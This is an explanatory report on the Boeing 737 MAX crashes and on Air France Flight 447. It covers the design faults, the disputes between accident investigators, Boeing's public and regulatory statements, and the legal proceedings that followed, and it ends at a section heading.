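Soon after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, this would mean one crash every two or three years. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds.

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying, relying on its emergency directive to limit the risk while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate only in December 2019, at a House hearing.

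The estimate is rough, and it described the risk over decades if nobody fixed the problem, so it does not mean the FAA expected another crash within months. But it is very hard to reconcile with Boeing's assurance that the MAX was as safe as any airplane ever flown. The estimate's assumption also looks too optimistic, since even the crew that landed safely had taken far longer than ten seconds.

Boeing knew of another fault that it did not mention in its November statement. The MAX should have displayed an "AOA DISAGREE" message whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, and Lion Air was not one of them.

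Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but decided that the message was not necessary for safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, its Safety Review Board looked at the matter again and reached the same conclusion. The board had made a similar decision about the 737's altimeters in 2004, but changed its mind after a crash.

The message did not require pilots to do anything, which gave Boeing some basis for its argument, but it would have given them something specific to write in the maintenance log. KNKT listed the missing message among the factors that contributed to the crash because it could have helped engineers find the bad sensor.

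### Had certification missed anything?

Muilenburg's claim that nothing had slipped through certification was partly true. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance, and that Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models. Most of the NTSB's seven recommendations therefore concerned the FAA's rules for all large aircraft, and only one was specific to the MAX.

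Following the rules is a limited defence if the regulator does not fully understand what it is approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation regulators, reported on the certification in October 2019. It found that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. Information about the system was scattered over several documents, and the FAA's technical staff did not know enough to judge it as a whole. The panel believed that with the full details, the staff would probably have asked for a closer examination, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. According to The Phnom Penh Post, the panel also found that the FAA lacked the manpower and expertise to evaluate MCAS fully.

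The House committee was harsher. It concluded that Boeing had failed in its design of the MAX and the FAA in its oversight, and it accused Boeing's management of a lack of transparency. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". Boeing's statements to the FAA about MCAS later led to criminal and civil proceedings.

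### Where Boeing was right

KNKT listed 89 findings about the Lion Air crash and did not attribute it to MCAS alone or to any other single cause (Bellamy, 2019). Many of the findings support what Boeing had said about maintenance.

In November 2018 Boeing pointed out that the preliminary report contained no record of how engineers installed or calibrated the replacement sensor, and did not state whether it was new. The sensor turned out to be second-hand. An American repair shop, Xtra Aerospace, had returned it miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees too high, and Lion Air's engineers did not catch the error when they installed the sensor. Investigators also found that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs, and that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the faults on earlier flights, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report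 calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*.

The captain of the previous flight told the engineers about the speed and altitude warnings, but not about the stick shaker or the decision to switch off the stabiliser motor. The captain's electronic safety report mentioned that the trim was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after Flight 610 crashed.

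KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, also criticised the crew of Lion Air Flight 610, who had shown weaknesses in training and did not manage the emergency effectively. They never cut power to the electric motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser.

These failings explain why the aircraft took off with a bad sensor, and partly why the crew lost control of it, but not why one bad sensor could put it in such danger. KNKT told the victims' families that MCAS depended too much on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Airlines everywhere sometimes install faulty parts, and pilots make mistakes under pressure. Designers of passenger aircraft are supposed to allow for both.

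### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The second crash tested Boeing's claim more directly, because the airline had received the November bulletin and the crew tried to follow it.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:38:43 | The captain's stick shaker activates just after take-off |
| 05:39:23 | The crew engage the autopilot on the third attempt |
| 05:39:55 | The autopilot disconnects as the flaps are retracting |
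| About 05:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates again; the captain trims back to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:37 | The first officer cuts power to the stabiliser motor |
| 05:41:20 | The overspeed warning starts, and continues to the end |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that trimming by hand is not working |
| About 05:43:12 | The crew have apparently restored power; the captain trims up twice, briefly |
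| 05:43:21 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units |
| 05:43:44 | The recorders stop |

Cutting the power stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' trim switches. The stabiliser was still 2.7 units too far nose-down for level flight, so the captain had to pull on the column with about 100 pounds of force. The crew could now correct the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand. Each unit took 15 turns, so they needed about 40, but the first officer could not turn the wheel.

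The bulletin included a note that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before switching off the motor. Ethiopia's investigators argued that this note did not match the checklist or crews' training, which was to cut the power immediately. Their analysis appears at length in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. People who tried the trim wheel for the investigators, in a simulator and on a Boeing test rig, found even one full turn extremely difficult. The rig could not reproduce conditions as bad as those on the flight.

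The aircraft was also flying much too fast because the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The false sensor reading had stopped the autothrottle from reducing thrust. The pilots received no warning of this and did not reduce thrust themselves.

### The investigators disagree

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave the most probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a false angle-of-attack reading. It described the activation as "unrecoverable". All ten contributing factors concerned the aircraft's design or the training and information Boeing had provided.

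The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS played a central part, but they disputed the Ethiopian report's account of the sensor and its treatment of the crew's performance. Boeing was an adviser to the US team, but the BEA had no obvious reason to protect the company, since France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. This makes the BEA's support for the American objections more persuasive.

The Ethiopian investigators believed that an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture had cut power to the sensor's heater and made the sensor fail. They had no direct proof, but the aircraft had had several odd problems since its delivery, including erratic altitude readings and a small backup engine that shut itself down three days before the crash. They also attributed the Lion Air crash to production defects, which contradicts KNKT's finding of a miscalibrated sensor.

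The NTSB and the BEA thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off together with the heater's wiring. In their view, the damage to the sensor caused the heater to fail, rather than the reverse. The recorded angle had jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the other sensor's reading stayed at about 15 degrees. Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, found that this pattern matched earlier bird strikes and that an internal failure could not produce it.

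Ethiopia pointed out that searchers had found no bird remains and no piece of the vane near the runway. The NTSB replied that the search took place eight days after the crash and missed the area the aircraft was flying over when the readings went wrong. Ethiopia's own investigators also warned in 2019 about birds at the same airport, after an eagle damaged another aircraft's engine.

The impact explanation fits the evidence better, because a failed heater would not normally move a vane to 74 degrees in less than a second, especially in clear weather. But the impact explanation is still an inference, and much of the technical work behind it came from a company with an interest in showing that its sensor had not failed on its own. In either case, MCAS acted on the false reading in the same way.

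The BEA thought that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the first minute of the flight, before MCAS activated. With the stick shaker running, the procedures called for the crew to turn off the autopilot and the autothrottle. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and neither pilot turned off the autothrottle. The pilots barely discussed what was wrong. The first officer had only about 300 hours of flying experience and seemed overwhelmed. The BEA also faulted the airline for distributing the MCAS information only through an electronic document system, which could not show whether pilots had understood it.

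The Ethiopian investigators discussed some of this behaviour but explained it differently. Boeing's bulletin described a sensor failure that occurs "during manual flight only", which a pilot could take to mean that the autopilot would solve the problem. But the sensor could fail at any time, and only MCAS depended on manual flight. The investigators also said that the FAA's directive did not tell pilots that MCAS worked only with the flaps up.

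They also complained that Boeing had not properly answered the airline's questions after the Lion Air crash. The NTSB cited a reply dated 3 December 2018. The part it quoted mostly repeats the bulletin, so Boeing may have replied without properly answering the questions.

The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and their failure to manage thrust. It argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. This position resembles Boeing's original defence. It does not really contradict the NTSB's 2019 report, despite some tension between them, because a recovery can be possible and still be more than a designer should count on from a crew facing several alarms at once. The Ethiopian investigators overstated the difficulty when they called the situation unrecoverable, since the Lion Air crew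 of 28 October had recovered from a similar situation, though at a lower speed and with a less severe loss of trim.

Readers of the Ethiopian report could not easily follow this argument. The NTSB and the BEA had both asked Ethiopia to append their comments, as Annex 13 entitled them to do, but Ethiopia linked to other documents instead. The NTSB (2022) then took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments on its own website.

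The NTSB published more comments in January 2023 because Ethiopia had added material to its final report on the 2019 crash that the agency had not seen. The NTSB (2023) objected to the new passages on electrical faults. It also said that the report's criticism of a lack of MCAS documentation was misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the failure to let the agency review the final version "unprecedented", according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). Boeing declined to comment.

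In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, accepted that Boeing was responsible for the MAX accidents but said the Ethiopian report was "deeply flawed" and looked like an attempt to hide failings by the crew and the airline. Javier de Luis, an MIT aerospace professor whose sister died on Flight 302, was distressed that the American and French agencies had disputed the report.

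## Boeing's statements before regulators, prosecutors and courts

The MAX crashes led to a long series of legal proceedings in the US. Boeing admitted to conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors had charged, and another jury found that an airline had not proved fraud. Differences in who had said what to whom help explain these seemingly contradictory results.

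| Proceeding | What it examined | Audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) orders | A press release of November 2018 and the chief executive's remarks of April 2019 | Investors | Penalties of $200 million and $1 million in 2022, with no admission |
| *United States v. Boeing* | What Boeing said about the speeds at which MCAS worked | FAA staff who set pilot training | Boeing admitted the facts; a judge dismissed the charge in 2025 |
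| The trial of Mark Forkner | What one Boeing pilot said on the same subject | The same FAA staff, and two US airlines | Acquittal in 2022 |
| LOT Polish Airlines' suit | What Boeing said before LOT committed to the MAX | One airline | Jury found fraud unproved in 2026 |
| Flight 302 families' suits | How much the families had lost | None | Three verdicts, from about $28 million to $49.5 million |
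| Delaware shareholder suit | Whether Boeing's directors had monitored safety | None | $237.5 million settlement in 2021 |

### What Boeing told investors

Of these proceedings, only the SEC's dealt directly with Boeing's public account of the crashes. In September 2022 the SEC (2022), which polices what listed companies tell investors, found two sets of statements misleading: the press release that called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", and Dennis Muilenburg's assurance to analysts and reporters, after the second crash, that nothing had slipped through certification.

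Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022), a law firm's summary of the order, explains how the press release came about. Earlier in November 2018, Boeing's Safety Review Board had decided that repeated unintended activation of MCAS was an "airplane safety issue" that needed a fix. The board was concerned about the crew's workload and how little time they might have before the aircraft became unrecoverable. Boeing's engineers concluded that they should redesign MCAS but that the fleet could keep flying in the meantime. The FAA reached similar conclusions but wanted the redesign much sooner.

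Muilenburg learned of the board's decision while Boeing's communications staff were drafting the release. Some drafts mentioned the planned software update. By 20 November Boeing's share price had fallen more than 11%, and Muilenburg complained in an email that the company was spending "too much time playing defense". After reading a draft of Indonesia's preliminary report, he told staff to add some of its facts and suggested that they remove the mention of the update. The release of 27 November therefore included the facts that pointed to Lion Air's pilots and engineers but left out the board's safety finding and the planned update. Boeing's shares rose 4.8% after it came out.

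Boeing had shown drafts of the release to the FAA and the NTSB. A senior NTSB official complained only after it was published, calling it "not appropriate" because its choice of facts led readers to Boeing's conclusion.

The April 2019 statements had a similar problem. An internal review had concluded that the certification of MCAS complied with FAA rules, so Muilenburg had some basis for what he said. But the reviewers also found gaps in the paperwork, including the lack of any recorded reason for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. They did not know about a 2016 chat in which a Boeing pilot wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing's lawyers had found the chat and told Muilenburg about it before he spoke, and he understood it to be "concerning", according to the part of the order that Legal Dive quotes.

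Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC accused them of negligence, which does not require an intent to deceive. It objected that Boeing had vouched for the MAX while leaving out information that a reasonable investor would have wanted. The SEC did not have to decide how safe the aircraft was.

Shareholders led by a Mississippi public pension fund made the more serious accusation of fraud in a class action over Boeing's statements in response to both crashes. The suit, described in *In re The Boeing Company Aircraft Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2022), also named Boeing's former chief financial officer.

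### What Boeing told the FAA's training evaluators

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need before they move to a new version of an aircraft. A separate FAA group judges whether the aircraft is safe to fly. On the same day, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge after three years if Boeing made the agreed payments and met certain conditions.

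Boeing admitted the facts set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. It had wanted the evaluators to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot can complete on a tablet in hours. It feared "Level D" training, which generally meant sessions in a full-flight simulator and would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines that already flew the older 737.

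In June 2015 Boeing employees told the training evaluators that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a corkscrew manoeuvre not expected on passenger flights. Boeing then extended the software's range from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, almost every speed at which the aircraft flies. It told the FAA's safety staff about the change but not the training evaluators, who provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

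That November Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, saw what looked like MCAS running at low speed in a simulator. "Oh shocker alerT!" he wrote to a colleague, adding the remark about having lied unknowingly. The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, since nobody had told them. Boeing admitted that both men knew from then on that the evaluators had been working from outdated information, and deliberately didn't tell them. Within days Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from the evaluators' draft report because it was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January 2017. The evaluators agreed, so US airlines' manuals and training omitted the software.

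The conspiracy Boeing admitted to lasted until about December 2018, after the Lion Air crash. In its last weeks, Boeing admitted, Forkner's colleague misled an evaluator about what he had known. He also caused Boeing to tell the evaluators in a presentation that they and Boeing had "discussed and agreed" on removing MCAS, without disclosing the chat. Boeing was giving the FAA a misleading history of MCAS at about the same time as it was reassuring the public.

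Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million, less than a tenth, was a fine. Airlines were to get $1.77 billion, minus anything Boeing had already paid them for the grounding, and the victims' families were to get $500 million. The fine equalled Boeing's own estimate of what simulator training would have cost it. Prosecutors set the fine at the bottom of the guideline range, although they said Boeing had frustrated their investigation for six months.

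Prosecutors also decided against an independent monitor because they believed that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's safety staff about MCAS's wider operating range. That last point is fair, but it also shows how narrow the case was. The charge did not cover the decision to rely on one sensor, the hazard rating or the press release.

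### The Forkner trial

A federal grand jury indicted Forkner in 2021 on six counts, but only four went to trial, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*. Those four alleged wire fraud against the FAA and two airlines. On 23 March 2022, after a trial of less than four days, a jury in Fort Worth deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him of all four.

The main question was whether Forkner knew that MCAS operated at low speeds. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times account reprinted by AviationPros, describes conflicting evidence. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that he had confirmed the change when Forkner phoned him after the simulator session. Forkner's lawyers replied that no email, text or memo recorded such a call, and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document with the old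 description of MCAS. Forkner's counterpart at the FAA testified that Forkner had lied.

The only defence witness, Boeing test pilot Barry St. Germain, said the chat described a simulator fault, which Forkner had reported and St. Germain had then got fixed. He said the real MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating. Boeing had given the same explanation when the chat became public in 2019. The testimony made the prosecution's most striking evidence much weaker, but it doesn't settle what Forkner knew. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and Forkner could have learned of that from Loffing whatever the simulator was doing.

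Boeing had admitted that Forkner knowingly deceived the FAA, but a jury that heard the evidence did not find this proved. The two results are legally compatible because Boeing had agreed not to dispute the facts in its own case, while Forkner had no such agreement and could make prosecutors prove each element beyond reasonable doubt. A company may also have good commercial reasons to accept a settlement that blames two mid-level pilots. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, told the Seattle Times that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but was a scapegoat.

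### From settlement to dismissal

The victims' families learned of Boeing's 2021 agreement too late to comment on it. The Justice Department had told a representative of some of them in 2020 that it was not investigating Boeing, and later apologised for what it called a miscommunication. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families who brought the challenge, which made them crime victims with a right to be consulted. His ruling was the closest the criminal case came to a finding about the cause of the crashes, but he made it only to decide who had rights under the victims' law. He later held that he had no power to change the agreement.

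In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's case history in *United States v. The Boeing Company*. FlightGlobal links this decision to the panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9 that January.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. According to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024), it would pay another $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024 over concerns about the monitoring, so Boeing never entered the plea, and he set the case for trial.

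There was no trial, because in May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) kept the fine and the $455 million, and added $444.5 million for the families, about $1.3 million for each person killed. It replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire. It also bars Boeing and anyone authorised to speak for it from publicly contradicting, in court or elsewhere, the facts the company has admitted. Presumably that rules out its old explanation that the chat was about a simulator fault.

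At a hearing in September 2025, relatives asked O'Connor to reject the agreement and appoint a special prosecutor, Fortune (2025) reported. He dismissed the charge on 6 November, but wrote that the agreement did not secure "the necessary accountability" to keep air passengers safe. Prosecutors had argued that a trial was risky. O'Connor called this "unserious", since they had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer, according to The Texas Lawbook. Forkner's acquittal gives the prosecutors little support, because he had not confessed. O'Connor granted the dismissal because he found no bad faith and believed that a judge could not refuse merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest.

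The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. They found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025, on a video call two weeks before signing. They also held that the victims' law gave them no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest, so they did not decide whether O'Connor had been right about that.

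The opinion attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. That sentence is background taken from an earlier ruling, and it gives a much narrower explanation than any of the safety investigations did.

### Airlines, families and shareholders

In another jury trial, LOT Polish Airlines claimed $153 million from Boeing, alleging that the company had misrepresented the MAX's safety to sell leases on the aircraft (Riley (2026), in *Jury Clears Boeing In LOT Polish Airlines' 737 Fraud Suit*). Boeing did not dispute the facts it had admitted to prosecutors, but argued that it had not defrauded LOT in its dealings with the airline, according to Exlitem's *Boeing beats LOT Polish Airlines in historic 737 MAX trial*.

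On 22 May 2026 the jury in Seattle found that LOT had proved neither fraudulent misrepresentation nor fraudulent concealment. ch-aviation's *Jury rejects LOT fraud claims against Boeing in MAX case* notes that LOT needed "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The verdict therefore doesn't mean that everything Boeing told LOT was accurate.

The families of people killed on Flight 302 did not have to prove that Boeing was at fault. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating them, and it has settled the vast majority of the claims. The few juries that have heard such cases decided only how much Boeing owed:

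- Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant: just over $28 million, in November 2025. The award included $10 million for her pain and suffering and $10 million for her family's grief, according to eNCA.
- Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old on her first major assignment for a global nonprofit: $49.5 million, on 13 May 2026 (Yamat (2026), in *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). Of this, $21 million was for what she went through on the flight. The Miami Herald reported that the court had dismissed the family's claim for punitive damages and that their lawyers planned to appeal.
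- Michael Ryan, a United Nations engineer: $29 million, in August 2026 (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

Garg's lawyers said the verdict "provides public accountability for Boeing's wrongful conduct", according to CBS News' *Family of U.N. consultant killed in Boeing 737 Max crash*. The verdict holds Boeing accountable only by requiring it to pay. The awards differ according to how much harm each jury thought the death had done to the victim and the family, so a larger award does not mean the jury took a harsher view of MCAS.

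In the Delaware case, two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, which lawyers call a derivative suit. The complaint, published by the New York State Comptroller, drew on a decade of board papers and on executives' emails. The funds argued that the board had no system for hearing about safety problems, ignored the Lion Air crash as a warning, and did not move to increase its oversight until the second crash. Boeing said the funds had cherry-picked documents to give a "misleading and incomplete picture" of the board's work, Air Freight News reported. The directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021, before trial.

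### Did Boeing answer for what it said?

There is a reasonable case for resolving the cases by agreement. In the criminal case alone, Boeing agreed to pay about $3.2 billion in fines and compensation, plus money for compliance. It created a board committee on aerospace safety, replaced much of its top leadership and had all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of the business units. Prosecutors said the 2025 agreement would produce a quicker and potentially better result than a trial. The families also got compensation without proving a design defect, which could have taken years.

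Many relatives see it very differently. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife and three children on Flight 302, said the families had only asked for a day in court. Javier de Luis, whose sister died on the same flight, said Boeing had "bought itself a get-out-of-jail-free card". Both statements appear in *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell. O'Connor had some sympathy with this view, pointing out that the government had wanted a monitor because Boeing failed to reform itself, but now trusted Boeing to reform with a consultant of its own choosing.

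The critics are right that no court has heard evidence on Boeing's main public claims, that the existing procedure was enough to protect passengers and that the MAX was as safe as Boeing said. The SEC's findings came in a settlement. But juries heard two fraud cases over what Boeing or its pilot had said about the MAX, and rejected both. The criminal trial that the families wanted would probably have added little about the design of MCAS, since the charge concerned what two pilots told the training evaluators. A civil trial on liability would have been a much better test, but it became unnecessary when Boeing accepted liability.

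## Air France Flight 447, 2009: one set of facts, opposite court rulings

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected after ice briefly blocked the airspeed probes, and one of the pilots then pulled the aircraft into a climb it could not sustain.

Airbus has been tried twice over this crash, whereas Boeing never stood criminal trial over the MAX. A Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in 2023, and an appeal court convicted both in May 2026. The judges disagreed much more about whether the companies' mistakes had caused the crash than about what happened on the flight.

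### From blocked probes to a stall

The A330 has three pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Its computers work out the airspeed from that pressure. The probes have electric heaters, but at high altitude ice crystals can collect inside the tubes faster than the heaters can melt them. The measured speed then drops sharply, usually for a minute or two. In an example from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), an aircraft flying at 272 knots would show a speed of 97 knots.

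When the airspeed measurements on Flight 447 became inconsistent, the autopilot and autothrust (Airbus's name for the autothrottle) disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law removes that protection and leaves the pilots with only a stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound.

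The captain had left the cockpit to rest, so two copilots were at the controls. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, and reconstructed the last minutes from them:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | At 35,000 feet the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnect. The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
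| 02:10:16 | The other copilot says, "We've lost the speeds". The nose is rising towards 11 degrees |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before the climb |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The pilot flying selects full thrust and continues to pull the nose up |
| About 02:11:06 | All three speeds agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft climbs to a peak of about 38,000 feet |
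| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is back at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speeds become valid and the stall warning returns |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings stop |

The original fault was survivable. The left-hand airspeed reading was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for about a minute at most. Airbus and the regulators expected pilots to keep control of the aircraft, recognise the fault and, if necessary, set a suitable nose angle and thrust until the readings recovered. Instead, the aircraft climbed at a peak rate of about 7,000 feet a minute, at which it lost speed much faster than the engines could restore it.

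In cruise at that altitude, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning. The second copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but the corrections were too small. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning.

### A warning that stopped in the stall

The stall warning depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false alarms, the A330 discards their readings when the measured speeds fall below 60 knots. Flight 447 was so deeply stalled that this happened, and the warning stopped when the danger was greatest. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it could bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot flying seems to have reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose, which made it stop again.

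The on-and-off stall warning is probably the best-known flaw in the design, but it cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had sounded without a break for 54 seconds before it first cut out. It better explains why the captain, who came back to a cockpit full of alarms, did not recognise the stall. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by then to recover.

The flight director may have mattered earlier. Its crossbars on each pilot's main display show how to steer to follow a selected path. After a disconnection, the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot re-engages them, but the crossbars disappeared and then came back by themselves whenever enough of the speed data agreed. When they returned, they were no longer set to hold the cruising altitude. Four seconds before the long stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet a minute.

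The BEA thought the pilot flying had probably followed the flight director bars, and that their reappearance made them seem trustworthy. It inferred this, because the recorders did not store the bars' positions. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch the flight director off, but neither copilot called for it.

Several other things made the stall harder to recognise. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The aircraft shook, as it does near a stall, but pilots had learned to associate shaking with flying too fast as well. The controls gave less of a clue than on a conventional aircraft, where a pilot has to pull back noticeably to approach a stall. In alternate law, an A330 with too little thrust can slow down and stall without anyone touching the stick. Certification authorities had accepted this because the aircraft normally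 has automatic protections, but Flight 447 had lost them.

### What the BEA concluded

The BEA's report described the accident as six events. The first was the disagreement between the measured speeds, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do, from the first control inputs to never diagnosing the stall. The factors it then listed as possible explanations mostly concerned training, cockpit displays and how the industry had handled earlier incidents. A company that wanted to blame the pilots could therefore quote the same report as the pilots' families, by citing the events rather than the factors.

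The BEA found that the copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had done their stall exercises in simulators at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. The BEA also noted that the aircraft's computers had detected the conflict between the airspeed readings but did not display a message about it. The pilots instead saw a rapidly changing list of consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

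Its findings on the probes were more favorable to Airbus. The aircraft's probes met stricter requirements than the certification standard, although the standard did not reflect real conditions at high altitude. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace that probe model, and the first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. EASA had studied the icing incidents and chosen not to require the replacement.

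The BEA was more critical of how Airbus, Air France and the regulators had learned from those incidents. They had exchanged much technical information, but they concentrated on the probes. They considered the risk under control because a procedure for lost airspeed existed and aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. They missed that crews were repeatedly not using the procedure. Other crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the BEA thought that this crew's failure to react to the first brief warnings could happen again, though it did not suggest that other crews would have pulled up into a stall.

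The BEA made 41 recommendations. It asked EASA to require regular practice in hand-flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and to revise the certification criteria for icing once researchers knew more about high-altitude clouds. It also wanted EASA and the FAA to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the crew of Flight 447 could not see directly. Other recommendations covered flight recorders, search and rescue, and the choice of a relief captain.

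### What the companies said

Both companies denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). In court, Airbus's lawyers argued that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident and so broke any causal link to the manufacturer.

The flight recorders support much of this. The aircraft responded correctly to the controls, the engines worked, and the pilots' inputs took it out of level flight. But the BEA also tried to explain why two qualified pilots could hear a stall warning for almost a minute and do the opposite of what a stall requires, and "pilot error" leaves that out.

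The companies' statements about the verdicts were also selective. After the conviction, Airbus pointed out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 decision not to hold a trial, the 2023 acquittal and what prosecutors had said at those stages. It did not mention that prosecutors had since changed their minds. They had appealed against the acquittal and argued at the second trial that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the failures and not given airlines the information they needed, according to RTTNews' *French court rules Air France and Airbus guilty in 2009 plane crash* (2026).

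Air France noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported. Appeal judges overturned both decisions.

### Acquittal in 2023

Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus on 29 August 2019, but appeal judges reversed that decision on 12 May 2021 and sent both companies to trial, according to a chronology published by the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial began in October 2022. After about two months of evidence, the prosecutors said it was "impossible" to convict, according to *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (Lec'hvien, 2023).

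On 17 April 2023 the court acquitted both companies but found that both had made mistakes. The judge, Sylvie Daunis, listed four acts of negligence by Airbus: it had not had the suspect probes replaced, it had withheld information from airlines, it had failed to see the pattern across different airlines' reports, and its cockpit display gave pilots less detail about the fault than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. The court also found Air France negligent in how it told pilots about the earlier incidents.

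The court acquitted Air France and Airbus because it could not establish with certainty that these failings caused the deaths. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," Daunis said, according to *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. She added that both companies remained responsible in civil law for the damage. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, summarized the ruling as finding the companies responsible but not guilty.

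### Conviction in 2026

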